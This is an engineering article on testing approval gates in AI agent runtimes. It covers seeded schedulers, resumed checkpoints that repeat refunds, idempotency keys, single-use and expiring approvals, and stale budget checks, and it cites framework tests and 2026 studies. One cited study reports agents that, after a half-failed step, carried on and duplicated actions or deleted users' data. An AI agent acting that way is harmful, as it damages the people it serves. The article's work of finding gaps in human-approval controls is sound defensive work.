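With two branches, the shop pays only once if one branch marks the approval as used before the other checks it. This happens in 10 of the 70 orderings. In the other 60, both branches find the approval unused and both pay. A simple test that finishes the first branch before starting the second is deterministic, but it passes every time because it always runs one of the 10 good orderings.

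A computer can try all the orders if the program is small. At one millisecond per run, 34,650 orders take about 35 seconds. With a fourth branch, there are 63,063,000 orders, which take more than 17 hours. Real branches also have far more than four steps, so tools that try every order, such as Loom, suit only very small programs. For larger ones, Khan points to Shuttle, a library from Amazon's AWS Labs that samples orders at random.

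### Schedulers that run from a seed

Random sampling can still give a deterministic test if the choices come from a generator with a fixed seed, because it produces the same choices on every run. A seeded scheduler keeps a list of tasks that are ready to continue, uses the generator to pick one, runs it to its next stopping point and repeats.

With two ready branches and an even choice at every step, each seed has a 5 in 8 chance of exposing the double refund. Five seeds would all miss it less than 1% of the time. A fault is harder to find if it appears only when the second branch runs from start to finish between the second and third steps of the first. Each seed then has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing it, and the tester needs 191 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

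In Khan's sweep of 1,000 seeded workflows, the seeds determined the shape of the graph and the position of the gate, but LangGraph still set the order of the tasks. A fuller test would also vary the task order.

Developers of distributed databases have taken this idea furthest, because their programs run on many machines that exchange messages in unpredictable order. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on Amazon's distributed SQL database, describes deterministic simulation testing, which it credits to the developers of FoundationDB, another database. The Aurora DSQL team made its code fully deterministic, in part by running it inside a deterministic thread scheduler. A simulated network then loses, delays and reorders messages.

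These simulations run at build time and are faster and cheaper than tests on real machines. The team uses them mainly to check how the database handles errors and failures because, in its experience, most bugs in complex distributed systems occur in that handling. After deployment, it also injects faults into the real system under load to confirm the simulation results.

*Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a similar design used for spacecraft software. Programs that normally run as separate processes run inside a single process, under a deterministic scheduler. Random noise shifts the times of events to simulate delayed messages, so engineers can try many timings and still repeat any of them. The scheduler can be simple because the software reacts to messages and never needs to be interrupted mid-task.

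The same approach suits the refund agent if its runtime can accept a substitute scheduler:

```
for seed in 1 to 1000:
    scheduler  = SeededScheduler(seed)
    model      = ScriptedModel(two refund calls in one reply)
    dispatcher = RecordingDispatcher()

    run the agent, approve one refund, let the run finish

    if dispatcher.log has more than one refund:
        save seed, scheduler.choices and dispatcher.log
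```

The saved seed makes a rare failure repeatable. *Execution replay and debugging*, a survey from 2000, explains that parallel programs can take a different path on every run even with the same input, so a developer can't rely on rerunning the program to examine a failure. Once the order of events is fixed, a developer can stop the program, inspect it or add more logging without losing the fault.

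A seed is less useful after the code changes. If a developer adds one stopping point to a branch, the generator's later choices apply to different tasks, and the old seed no longer produces the order that failed. The sketch therefore also saves the scheduler's choices. From these, the developer can write a small regression test that forces the two important events into the bad order, such as "both branches check the approval before either marks it", and that will keep working after many unrelated changes.

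The scheduler also has to control every task. Python's asyncio switches between tasks only where the code waits for something, so a substitute scheduler can control those switches. But many agent runtimes run ordinary blocking tools on separate threads, and the operating system decides when those threads run. OpenAI's kit does this by default, according to Khan. A tester can replace such a tool with one that the scheduler controls, but the test then no longer covers what happens when the tool runs on a separate thread.

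Simulated time needs similar care. *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) describes a simulator that puts the clock and the network behind replaceable interfaces. Nothing changes between events, so the clock jumps straight to the next one, and a scenario covering hours or days finishes in seconds or minutes.

A simpler simulator might instead advance the clock by a fixed amount each time the scheduler runs a task. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) warns that tying timeouts to scheduler events can give a hostile scheduler powers the tester did not intend. For example, if each task adds one second and an approval expires after 60, a scheduler that keeps choosing the other branch could run 60 quick tasks and expire the approval before the reviewer's answer is processed. In a real system, those tasks might take a few milliseconds,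 so the test would report a lost refund that the simulator caused.

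## Does resuming a run repeat work?

When a runtime resumes a paused run in a new process, it may repeat actions it completed before the pause, which Khan's contract forbids. Whether it repeats them depends mainly on how it returns to the point where it paused.

Suppose the shop now lets the agent pay small refunds by itself but wants a person to approve every replacement. A developer puts both into one step of the workflow:

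```
def settle_complaint():
    issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)
    answer = pause("Also send a new teapot?")
    if answer == "approve":
        send_replacement(order=1182)
```

Some runtimes resume by rerunning the step from its first line. On the second pass, `pause` returns the staff member's answer instead of pausing. This is easy to build because the runtime doesn't have to save the function's local variables or its position, but everything before the pause runs a second time. Other runtimes record the result of each finished piece of work and restore it when the run resumes. When the resumed run reaches the refund, it uses the recorded result, "refunded", and doesn't call the tool.

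| Event | Refunds if the step runs again | Refunds if the runtime restores results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the refund | 1 | 1 |
| The run pauses and the process ends | 1 | 1 |
| Staff approve, and a new process resumes the run | 2 | 1 |
| The agent sends the replacement | 2 | 1 |

If a staff member rejects the replacement, the runtime still issues a second refund, because it has to repeat the refund before it reaches `pause`.

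### A test that crosses a process boundary

The test runs the agent up to the pause, saves the state, ends the process, and finishes the run in a new one.

```
# process 1
run = start(message, script_1, effects="effects.db")
assert run.is_waiting_for_approval
assert count("effects.db", "refund 1182") == 1
save(run.state, "paused.json")
end the process

# process 2
run = load("paused.json", script_2, effects="effects.db")
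run.approve()
assert count("effects.db", "refund 1182") == 1
assert count("effects.db", "replacement 1182") == 1
```

The file `paused.json` is a checkpoint fixture. A tester can keep it with a copy of the effect log and start later tests from the second half. Saving and loading usually take a few lines of code. In LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a guide to its workflow framework, `to_dict()` turns the run's context into data and `from_dict()` rebuilds it, even in a different process.

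The effect log has to be on disk. A log in memory would be empty when the second process starts, so a repeated refund would look like the only one.

It also matters that a test actually ends the process, because simulating a crash inside a running process can give a different result. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, compared the two on LangGraph. A parallel task that had already finished ran again when the run resumed after the process had died, but not when a task failed with an exception and the same process retried the run.

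The scripted model's position in its script is also state. Temporal's test helper keeps that position in memory only while the worker process runs, so a new worker would start again with the refund request and cause the same false alarm as a script that restarts when it runs out. The sketch therefore gives the second process its own script, which begins with the reply due after the approval.

### Which runtimes repeated the action

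In the July study, Khan placed an action before an approval request in the same step, then counted how many times the action ran before and after he approved the request. Approval made the action run a second time in both the Python and JavaScript editions of LangGraph, but not in LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework or OpenAI's agent kit. Microsoft's and OpenAI's runtimes store completed results with the saved run, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step. He could not test CrewAI this way because it can't save the state of a crew that has tools.

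LangChain documents LangGraph's behavior, so a developer who has read the documentation can avoid the repeat by moving the refund into an earlier node. In all 1,000 random workflows from the last section, the node containing the approval request ran again, but each action that had completed in its own node executed only once. LangChain also suggests splitting a node with several operations into tasks, whose results LangGraph records separately.

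Separate nodes help less after a crash. In the August tests, Khan killed LangGraph 1.2.9 after it had saved a completed task's result to disk. The new process ran the task again, although the documentation says results are saved so that "you don't re-run the successful nodes". He then tested a two-task workflow that writes to its store five times, using a wrapper around the store to make the process crash after each of the five writes in turn. The run recovered each time, but it repeated completed work unless all five writes had gone through.

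| Runtime | After an approval pause | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | Repeats actions earlier in the same node | Repeats a completed task |
| LangGraph.js | Repeats actions earlier in the same node | Not tested |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No repeat if the wait has its own step; repeats if the step waits partway through | Restarts an unfinished step, according to its guide |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No repeat | Not tested |
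| OpenAI's agent kit | No repeat | Not tested |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Repeats a completed method |
| pydantic-graph | No repeat | Can't resume if the crash came inside a node |

The verdict in the LlamaIndex row can depend heavily on how the developer writes the workflow. The July probe found no repeated work. In August Khan also tried `wait_for_event`, which lets a step wait for a person partway through, and the code before the wait ran twice. LlamaIndex tells developers to expect this and to make that code safe to repeat.

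CrewAI's result is the best argument for keeping an effect log outside the runtime. Khan's test flow had two methods, the first adding 1 to a counter and the second adding 10. The first method finished, the second crashed, and he restored the flow from its checkpoint. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring doesn't re-run completed work, but the first method ran again. The counter still ended at the correct total of 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values. If the first method had charged a customer's card, it would have charged the card twice, and the saved state would still have looked correct.

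pydantic-graph has the opposite fault. After a crash inside a node, it refused to load the file it had written itself. It therefore repeated nothing, and only the assertion that one replacement goes out catches it.

### Approving twice, rejecting late and loading an old checkpoint

Several other tests use the same fixture. In one, the staff member's approval arrives again after the run has finished, perhaps because a browser resent it. The log should not change. LangGraph passed this test on all three of its stores, though it ignored the extra approval without telling the caller. pydantic-graph raised an error, which is more useful to anyone trying to find out why a message arrived twice.

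A second answer that differs from the first is harder to judge. Khan answered the same saved approval request in LangGraph twice, first with "true" and then with "false". LangGraph's documentation describes this kind of address as a way to go back and try another branch, but the second call returned the first answer. In a run with a live model, the reviewer edited the decision, and the tool ran again with the old value.

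Khan argues that part of this problem lies in the message format. Suppose a second "approve" arrives for the same request. It may be a repeated delivery, which the runtime should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the branch again, which it should carry out. If the runtime can't observe any difference between the two cases, it must treat them the same way and will get one of them wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help. The sender has to add something to the message that distinguishes the two, such as an attempt number, and the test should send one message of each kind.

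In the late-rejection test, the second process rejects instead of approving. The log should contain one refund and no replacement, and the tester should let the run finish before counting. Durable waiting itself seems to work well. Khan killed processes while they were waiting for a decision, and all three runtimes that support such a wait kept the request and executed the gated action only once after the request was answered.

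The remaining fixture is a checkpoint from an older version of the shop's software. Approvals can stay open for months, so a developer may well change the code while a run is paused. For example, the old version might have saved the refund amount as 40, in euros, while the new one reads amounts in cents. The type is correct and the number is plausible, so the checkpoint would load without an error and the customer would get 40 cents. The test should pass if the new version either converts the amount correctly or raises an error before taking any action.

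Khan's contract doesn't cover converting state between versions. He says only that somebody must convert the old state explicitly before a run resumes, and he warns against runtimes that do it silently. His tests show that a developer can't rely on the runtime to detect bad state. When a node put an empty value into a list that should have held only text, LangGraph saved it. If this happened at the end of the run, no error appeared. If it happened midway through, the error appeared one superstep later, after LangGraph had saved the bad checkpoint to disk.

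The tester should keep one such file for every release that might still have paused runs. Files that an attacker has altered and approvals that expire while a run is paused need separate tests.

### The comparison with Temporal

A common reply to results like LangGraph's is to recommend a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, on which Khan also ran his July probes. Temporal separates workflow code, which decides what happens next, from activities, which do the work. It records the result of every finished activity. After a restart, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning but returns the recorded result for each call to a finished activity.

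| Test on Temporal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Action before an approval wait, then a new worker | Executes once |
| Action in parallel with an approval wait | Executes before any decision |
| Cancellation of a blocking activity without heartbeats | The action lands after the caller sees the cancellation |
| Cancellation of the same activity with heartbeats | No action |
| Activity that runs past its deadline | The action lands after the caller sees the timeout |

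For the first row, Khan shut down the worker, turned off its cache, delivered the decision and started a new worker, which had to go through the full history. The count stayed at 1. This follows from the design, so developers don't have to arrange their code to get it.

He had also turned off automatic retries so that they couldn't create duplicates and skew the comparison. That is reasonable, but it leaves out a case that matters to a shop. If a worker dies after the payment service has issued a refund but before Temporal has recorded it, then with retries on, the next worker can issue the refund again.

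The engine doesn't solve the problems in the other rows. The parallel action went out before the decision, as described in the last section. An activity can receive a cancellation only through heartbeats, short messages it sends to the server while it works, so a blocking payment call that sends none carries on after someone cancels it. After a missed deadline, Temporal's log recorded that the activity had completed.

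Temporal documents its rules for cancellation and timeouts, so those results don't contradict its documented behavior either. Khan recommends an engine like Temporal for new systems but notes that moving an existing agent to one means rewriting its control flow. His external gate also held the parallel action in Temporal, with the same short wrapper as elsewhere.

### Idempotency keys

Even if the runtime repeats a call, the service that receives it can avoid repeating the action. The caller attaches an idempotency key, which names the intended action, as SoundGate's keys do. For example, when the service first receives a request with the key `refund:1182`, it pays the refund and stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. The runtime can then run a step any number of times, provided that every attempt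 carries the same key and the service checks it.

As with SoundGate, a developer can write the key into the code or compute it from the call's arguments. Khan also names a third source, the identifier that the runtime gave the call. Written and computed keys normally stay the same on re-execution, because the second pass reaches the same call with the same arguments. The runtime's identifier may change, since some runtimes create a new one each time.

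A deterministic test can hide this fault. If the test replaces random identifiers with a generator that has a fixed seed, the second process starts from the same seed and produces the same key. The fake payment service recognises the key, and the test passes. In production the key differs and the shop pays twice. The test should give the second process a different seed.

Computed keys fail when the agent itself decides how to continue, because it may phrase the same action differently. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code, each making several changes. When a block fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and carries on, although some of the changes have already taken effect. The researchers sampled 200 suspected cases from recorded runs of ten models and used the database to confirm that 145 were half-finished. Of the 143 whose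 outcome they could determine, 30 led to lasting harm. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate of lasting harm at 24.6%.

Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an action. A rule that flags repeated calls found 75% of the duplications, which suggests that an idempotency key computed from the call would also miss some. The other harmful recoveries deleted a user's data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, and no idempotency key prevents those errors. The rule therefore found only 41% of all the harm.

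A scripted test can reproduce the duplicate. The first scripted block refunds 40 euros for order 1182 and then calls a function that fails. The second block refunds the order again, but writes the amount as 40.00 and adds a reason. If the key depends on the exact text of the arguments, the log will show two refunds.

If the connection breaks after the runtime sends the refund request, a working key prevents a second payment, but the runtime has no record of whether the first one went through, so the agent can't tell the customer. To find out, the runtime has to query the payment service, which engineers call reconciliation.

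In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) built a runtime with authorization, a ledger of actions, keys checked by the target system, and reconciliation, then injected ten kinds of fault into it. Xu used 96 recorded model replies to 24 constructed cases and counted actions with a log on the target's side. In 200 trials with crashes and replays, the full runtime repeated no actions, while at least two simpler designs each repeated 117. With reconciliation switched off, the runtime still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

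The crash test for the refund agent should therefore check that, after the restart, the log shows one refund and the saved run records that refund as paid. These results come from one author's benchmark on single machines, so the rates are weak evidence about production, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

### Approvals that work only once

Another defence is to attach the limit to the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions*, the September preprint that introduced EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task and to one attempt at the action. If someone blocks a vendor after a payment to it was approved, the approval no longer applies. Before the action starts, the runtime claims the approval in one indivisible operation, so a retry or a competing worker cannot use it again.

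The order of claiming and paying decides what a crash between them does:

| Order | State after the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Claim the approval, then pay | Approval spent, no money moved | No refund until somebody approves again |
| Pay, then claim the approval | Money moved, approval still valid | A second refund |

*Beyond Approved Actions* uses the first order, which is safer for payments. Like SoundGate, it can leave a customer waiting for a refund that staff have already approved. If the approval has been used but no response came back, the runtime's own records don't show whether the money moved. EffectMatch treats such a result as indeterminate and stops later tasks from continuing automatically.

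EffectMatch also saves its decisions, so that a new process can't treat a failed action as successful. In the paper's worked example, an approved change to an invoice triggers a hidden second change in the database. The runtime undoes both and records a rejection. Two workers that start afterwards read the record and don't begin the task that depended on the invoice. On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every clean run and blocked every incorrect change the researchers tried.

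Claiming has to be indivisible because two processes may resume the same run at once. Khan had two processes approve the same paused LangGraph run simultaneously, using a shared on-disk database. The gated action executed twice in all ten trials. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 executions in all ten trials. Each process read the request as open before any other marked it as answered. The saved state afterwards showed only one execution.

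Several processes can execute the same approved step even if their approvals arrive at different times, because the request stays open until the step has finished. A slow payment call therefore leaves more time for a second approval. When the step took two seconds, four processes whose approvals came up to a second apart all executed it. A tester can make the race deterministic with a substitute tool that waits to write its log entry until the second process has sent its approval and has either started the tool or been refused. A correct runtime produces one log entry. Khan's repair claims the approval in the shared store before any step runs, and in his tests it let one process through and refused the rest.

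This can happen without anyone clicking twice. *Concurrent Executions*, a page in the documentation of DBOS, another workflow engine, describes a monitor that wrongly marks a machine as failed, for instance while a new version is being installed. A second machine then takes over the run while the first, a "zombie", is still working on it.

Existing tests may not check what happens when two workers write to the same run. In a LangChain forum thread, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a developer reports running LangGraph's official test suite for stores on three of them, including one he had written to accept changes from any number of workers on the same run. All three got full marks because none of the suite's 89 checks involves a second writer.

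### The same crash on two machines

Khan's crash test on two machines shows that a crash at a given point can leave different data on disk, although every test so far assumes the data will be the same. When LangGraph finishes a task, it saves the task's result and a new checkpoint for the whole run. It sends both writes to a thread pool, where they can finish in either order. If the process dies between them, the disk holds only the write that finished first.

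On one machine, the restarted run used the recorded result, but on the other it executed the node again and duplicated its action. This happened in LangGraph's strictest setting, "sync", which LangChain describes as writing every checkpoint before the run continues. That description doesn't specify whether the checkpoint or the node's result is recorded first.

He reported the fault to LangGraph's maintainers. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate on different operating systems and processors. Three proposed changes would make the runtime save the result before the checkpoint.

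An in-memory fake store will almost never reveal this fault. It finishes each write immediately, so the writes normally land in the order they arrive. It also disappears with the process, so a crash loses both writes. If the tester simulates the crash with an exception to keep the store alive, both writes are usually there when the run resumes. The fake is a good place to keep a checkpoint, but it can't represent the state that causes the fault, in which only one of the writes has survived.

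A better substitute writes to disk and lets the test choose the order:

```
for first in ["result", "checkpoint"]:
    store = OrderedStore("run.db", first)
    start the run
    # the store holds both writes, then saves only the first
    kill the process
    resume from "run.db" in a new process
    assert count("effects.db", "refund 1182") == 1
```

The store must confirm a write only after saving it. If the runtime correctly waits for confirmation of the result before sending the checkpoint, the store will never hold both writes at once. The test then needs a deadline, after which it lets the result through and records that the dangerous order can't occur.

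In August, Khan built a store of this kind, which delays every result until after the next checkpoint. He crashed LangGraph 1.2.9 under each order. The data on disk differed, as expected, but the runs recovered in the same way and repeated the same amount of work. This weakens the claim that the order alone explains the difference between the two machines, at least for that release and that small workflow.

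This result doesn't show that LangGraph avoids repeating work, however. The same release repeated a completed task even when every write had reached the disk, so the two orders probably agree because both repeat the work. A test that only compared the two recoveries would pass, but the assertion in the sketch would fail in both cases because it counts the refunds in each.

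## Expired approvals, timeouts and cancellation

A single-use approval can still reach the dispatcher too late, so operators put time limits on approvals, tool calls and whole runs. Testing a five-minute limit in real time takes five minutes per case, and a test can hit the exact limit only by luck. With an injected clock, a test can skip the wait and set the time to exactly the limit.

### A clock that the test moves

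Code usually gets the time from a built-in function, such as Python's `time.time()`, but code with an injected clock gets it from an object that the caller passes in. That object returns the machine's time in production and, in a test, a number that only the test can change.

```
class FakeClock:
    def __init__(self, now=0):
        self.now = now
        self.timers = []              # pairs of due time and action

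    def time(self):
        return self.now

    def call_at(self, due, action):
        self.timers.append((due, action))

    def advance(self, seconds):
        end = self.now + seconds
        while a timer is due at or before end:
            remove the earliest one
            self.now = its due time
            run its action
        self.now = end
```

Code that compares times calls `time`, and code that waits, such as a timer that rejects a refund nobody has decided on, registers with `call_at`. The `advance` method stops at each due time, so an action due at second 300 reads the time as 300 even if the test moves from 0 to 310 in one call. If `advance` jumped straight to 310, the action would read 310 and might set its next timer ten seconds late.

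Starting the fake clock at 0 helps expose code that still calls `time.time()` directly. Zero usually represents 1 January 1970, so code that mixes the fake and real clocks compares times more than fifty years apart, and at least one test is likely to fail.

Temporal's test server has a fake clock that can skip time automatically or on command, according to *Testing*, Temporal's guide for Python developers. In automatic mode it fast-forwards timers, so a workflow that sleeps for a day finishes in seconds. A test that has to approve a refund at second 290 needs the manual method, `env.sleep(290)`. All tests on one server share its clock, so skipping a day in one test can make an approval expire in another. Temporal advises running tests with different time settings one after another or on separate servers.

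### Wall-clock and monotonic time

Computers keep two kinds of time, and an expiry test needs both. Wall-clock time is the date and time of day. It can jump forwards or backwards when the machine synchronises with a time server or an administrator corrects it. Monotonic time never goes backwards, so it is the right choice for measuring elapsed time. But it counts from an arbitrary point, often when the machine booted, so readings can't be compared across machines or reboots.

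Suppose a machine has been running for 50,000 seconds when the refund agent asks for approval, and the runtime saves a monotonic deadline of 50,300. If the machine reboots, its monotonic clock restarts near zero, and the approval has almost 14 hours left instead of five minutes.

A saved deadline has to be a wall-clock time. ZeroGate (Wang, 2026), a gate that checks signed approvals, uses the wall clock to decide whether an approval is still valid. Wang's experiments time each step with the monotonic clock.

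Wall clocks on two machines can show different times. If the dispatcher's clock runs 20 seconds behind the approver's, an approval for 300 seconds lasts 320. Wang ran the client and the approval service on separate machines but did not record the difference between their clocks, so the size of this error is unknown. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, take the time from the system that holds the policy data and ignore the caller's clock. Otherwise, a caller could extend an approval by reporting an earlier time.

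For these tests, the fake clock needs both a wall reading and a monotonic reading. Its `advance` method moves both, a second method sets only the wall reading, and a simulated reboot restarts the monotonic reading from a new value.

### An approval valid for 300 seconds

Suppose the agent makes an approval request at second 0, and the shop has set it to expire at second 300. Once approved, the refund may still wait in a queue or for a free worker before it goes out. The test therefore needs a point between approval and dispatch where it can hold the refund.

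```
clock = FakeClock(wall=0, monotonic=50000)
run = start(message, script, policy, dispatcher, clock)

clock.advance(290)
hold the payment queue
run.approve()
clock.advance(20)
release the payment queue

assert number of refunds in dispatcher.log == 0
```

The other cases change only the times and what happens in between.

| Approved at | Dispatched at | Other event | Refunds | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
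| 100 | 299 | None | 1 | An approval works until its limit |
| 100 | 300 | None | 1 or 0 | The shop chooses whether the limit itself is valid |
| 100 | 301 | None | 0 | An approval stops working after its limit |
| 290 | 310 | None | 0 | The runtime checks expiry at dispatch |
| 100 | 310, then 250 | Somebody sets the wall clock back 60 seconds after the first refusal | 0 | An expired approval stays expired |
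| 100 | 400 | The process stops at 200, and a new one resumes the run at 400 | 0 | A restart does not extend the deadline |

If an approval expires at 300 seconds, accepting it and refusing it at exactly that time are both defensible. ZeroGate accepts an approval at its expiry time and refuses it afterwards. If the clock drops fractions of a second, this rule keeps the approval valid until 300.999 seconds. The choice matters most when two parts of the system differ, for example if the staff's screen shows a request as expired while the dispatcher still pays it. Swapping `<=` for `<` is also a common deliberate fault for testing whether a test suite detects mistakes.

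The case of approval at second 290 and dispatch at second 310 matters most, because only a check at dispatch enforces the shop's rule. If the runtime checks expiry only at approval, the refund goes out, because the staff member answered in time. That check limits how long staff have to answer, but not how long the shop can act on their answer. If the payment queue is stuck for two days, the refund goes out two days later. A runtime that restarts the count at approval would also send the refund, since its limit would be second 590.

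The timer that Khan recommends for SoundGate limits only the time for a decision. In his test, with a half-second limit, the timer's rejection stood even when the action came back or a valid approval arrived late. An action that staff approved in time was released normally, and the timer had no effect when it fired afterwards. SoundGate doesn't limit how long the wrapper can take to make the payment after the release, so a shop that wants such a limit has to add a check in the wrapper.

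A dispatch check also blocks some refunds that staff approved in good faith. A matching test should approve at 290, dispatch at 295 and require exactly one refund. When the dispatch comes too late, the runtime should notify staff, or the customer will be left waiting for a refund that won't arrive.

Moving the clock backwards exposes a runtime that recalculates an approval's validity on every attempt. Such a runtime refuses the refund at 310 but accepts the approval again once the wall clock reads 250. ZeroGate probably has this weakness, because a refusal doesn't use up the approval. Wang assumes that clocks are trustworthy. Saving "expired" as a final state, like "rejected", fixes the weakness.

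That repair doesn't help if the clock moves back before anyone tries to use the approval. While the process is running, it can also check the deadline against monotonic time and refuse if either clock shows that the deadline has passed. After a restart, it has only the wall clock. It can save the latest wall time it has seen and refuse to act while the clock reads earlier than that.

The restart case catches several mistakes. A runtime that saves "100 seconds left" and resumes the countdown at 400 seconds accepts the approval until 500. One that starts a new 300-second timer on restart accepts it until 700. A control test resumes at 250 seconds, while the approval is still valid, and requires one refund. Without this control, a runtime that loses every approval on restart would pass.

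The second process needs a fake clock that starts at 400. If it starts at 0 again, the saved deadline of 300 appears to be in the future, and a correct runtime will pay the refund and fail the test. The monotonic reading, however, should start at a new value, so that the test catches a runtime that saved the old one.

### The check at the moment of release

ZeroGate makes three main checks before it releases a request. The request must match the approved one, the approval must still be valid, and the approval must not have been used before. For the first check, a trusted part of the runtime rebuilds the request from the data it is about to send. In one of Wang's examples, an approval for a refund of 40 units doesn't cover a smaller refund of 30. If all the checks pass, the gate marks the approval as used and writes a receipt in a single database transaction.

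An early version of the gate could release a request after its approval had expired. It read the clock before waiting for the database's write lock, which it needs to mark an approval as used. If an approval expired at time 300, the gate could read 299, wait two seconds for the lock and release the request at 301. Wang found the fault with a test in which another process held the lock until the approval had expired. The corrected gate reads the clock after it gets the lock, and Wang repeated the cloud and fault experiments with this version.

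None of the cases in the table would have found this fault, because no other process competes for the lock in them. A test for it holds the lock, starts the dispatch, advances an injected clock past the limit, releases the lock and checks that the dispatch is refused. The test is quick to run because it doesn't wait for real time to pass.

ZeroGate's release comes before the action itself. In Wang's experiments, the action was an upload to cloud storage, and the service that performed it rechecked the approval's validity whenever a request arrived, including on retries. Wang killed the client after the gate had released an upload but before the client had sent it. The test program then delivered the saved request within the approval's original five minutes, and the upload succeeded. After that, the service would have refused the request, and the gate would not have released the used approval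 again. Wang leaves renewal to a separate design. A shop whose refund approval expired this way would have to confirm that the refund hadn't gone out and then ask for a new approval.

These tests come from a single author at one company, with one recorded run per fault scenario. They show that the mechanism can work but give little evidence of how often it fails.

Approving actions early is meant to save time. In 4,800 uploads, Wang compared approvals prepared in advance with approvals requested at the last moment. With 32 workers, preparation cut the 95th-percentile duration of the final step from 334 to 10 milliseconds. But the mean time from preparation to verified upload rose from about 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, because prepared uploads had to wait for the rest of their batch. The facts that justified an approval can change during that wait.

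### When the facts change before the limit

Suppose the shop may pay out at most 1,000 euros in refunds in any 24 hours, and it has already paid 950. A staff member checks the total and approves a 40-euro refund for order 1182. Ten seconds later, another run pays a 30-euro refund. The approval is still well within its time limit, but using it would bring the total to 1,020 euros. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

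The obvious remedy is to check the facts again at dispatch. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) does this with revision numbers. Each permission θ records the revision κ of the object it concerns, and the runtime must obey the rule

Stale(θ, κ) ≺ TryAdmit(θ) ⇒ ¬NewAccept(θ).

The dispatcher must reject a permission if the object has moved past the recorded revision before the permission is used. It must compare the revisions and write the change in one atomic step, because otherwise another change could occur between the two. A database can do this with a statement that updates order 1182 only if its revision is still 7. A test uses a substitute store that pauses after the comparison, allows a competing change and then continues.

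In the example, however, order 1182 hasn't changed. The other refund was for a different order and changed only the shop's daily total. A revision check on order 1182 would pass, and the shop would exceed its limit. The approval has to be tied to every fact it depends on, including totals across orders.

Rechecking the current policy may not be enough either. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether the rules allow an action now and whether the reasons for approving it still hold. Say a staff member approves a refund because the courier reported the parcel as damaged, and the courier then withdraws the report. The refund is still below every limit, so it passes a policy check, but the reason for approving it no longer holds. The paper's system records what each approval relied on and cancels the approval if that changes.

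In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held back 14 of the approved actions, but the remaining one had already taken effect and needed a compensating action. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it outperforms other dispatch checks.

A recheck is also only as current as the data it reads. ZeroGate compares each approval with its own stored copy of the policy and revocation state. As Wang acknowledges, if an administrator revokes an agent's access elsewhere and the copy doesn't change, the approval still matches the copy and the gate releases the action. Local checks still catch changes that reach the copy. When Wang removed the freshness checks from a reference policy, it allowed 240 of 1,360 requests that it should have stopped, compared with none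 with the checks in place. Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so these numbers are not error rates for real traffic.

### Keeping an approval usable while people decide

Rechecking protects the shop's budget, but it can waste the staff member's decision. Peng and Wu measure this effect in an August 2026 preprint. Their prototype, MasuGate, evaluates policies against shared data such as budgets and ties each decision to the action that follows it.

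In one experiment, a transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget tried to proceed. Peng and Wu compared five ways of handling the wait:

| Method | Unrelated transfers completed before the decision | Competitor for the same budget | Approval still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the decision | 0 of 16 | Waits | Yes |
| Release the global lock and recheck later | 16 of 16 | Goes first | No |
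| MasuGate, recheck later | 16 of 16 | Goes first | No |
| MasuGate, hold this budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then denied | Yes |
| MasuGate, reserve the amount | 16 of 16 | Denied before the decision | Yes |

None of these methods overspends the budget, so all five would pass a test that checked only for overspending, including the one that stops all other work and the two that make the approval useless. The tester also needs to check that the approved transfer goes through and that unrelated transfers don't have to wait for it.

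A larger experiment used 64 clients, up to 64 teams with separate budgets, and a one-second approval delay. Rechecking lost every pending approval because the workload always had a competitor use the budget first, so this loss rate isn't one to expect in ordinary use. Holds and reservations lost none, but they slowed unrelated work under heavy load. With 64 teams, 7.5% of unrelated transfers finished during the approval delay under holds and 12.4% under reservations, compared with 18% under MasuGate's recheck. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queueing and database overhead in their prototype.

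Peng and Wu also compared MasuGate with two existing governance tools on a simulated purchasing workflow that didn't use a language model. On average, 2.6 of 14.2 approvals lost their basis under Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, compared with 19.2 of 20.8 under a tool called Omnigent and none under MasuGate. Half of the workflows competed for the same team budget and stock, so the gap would probably be smaller in a system with less competition. Peng and Wu also configured the rival tools themselves, which may have widened the gap.

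If the shop reserves 40 euros for a pending refund and the approval expires, the runtime has to return that amount to the daily allowance. Otherwise, refunds that will never go out gradually use it up. Peng and Wu treat the maximum age of a request as a separate rule for the operator to set. A test of this rule can advance the clock to 301 and check that another refund can use the 40 euros.

MasuGate's 24-hour budget counts only payments made strictly after the start of the window, so a refund paid exactly 24 hours ago no longer counts. After waiting for an approval, MasuGate reads the time again before it rechecks the budget. A test can check both rules by advancing an injected clock so that an old refund leaves the window while a new one is pending.

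A shorter time limit on an approval leaves less time for the facts to change, but no limit can guarantee that the approval is still sound. *Approved Too Late (2026)* considers how long an approval remains valid when an LLM judges changes to a running system that keeps changing on its own. For the refund agent, 300 seconds might be far too long if the approval depends on a budget that many runs share, and needlessly short if it depends on a teapot having arrived broken.

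### Actions that land after a stop

Khan's contract also forbids any action after the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout. A test of this rule can use events instead of delays, so its result doesn't depend on the machine's speed.

```
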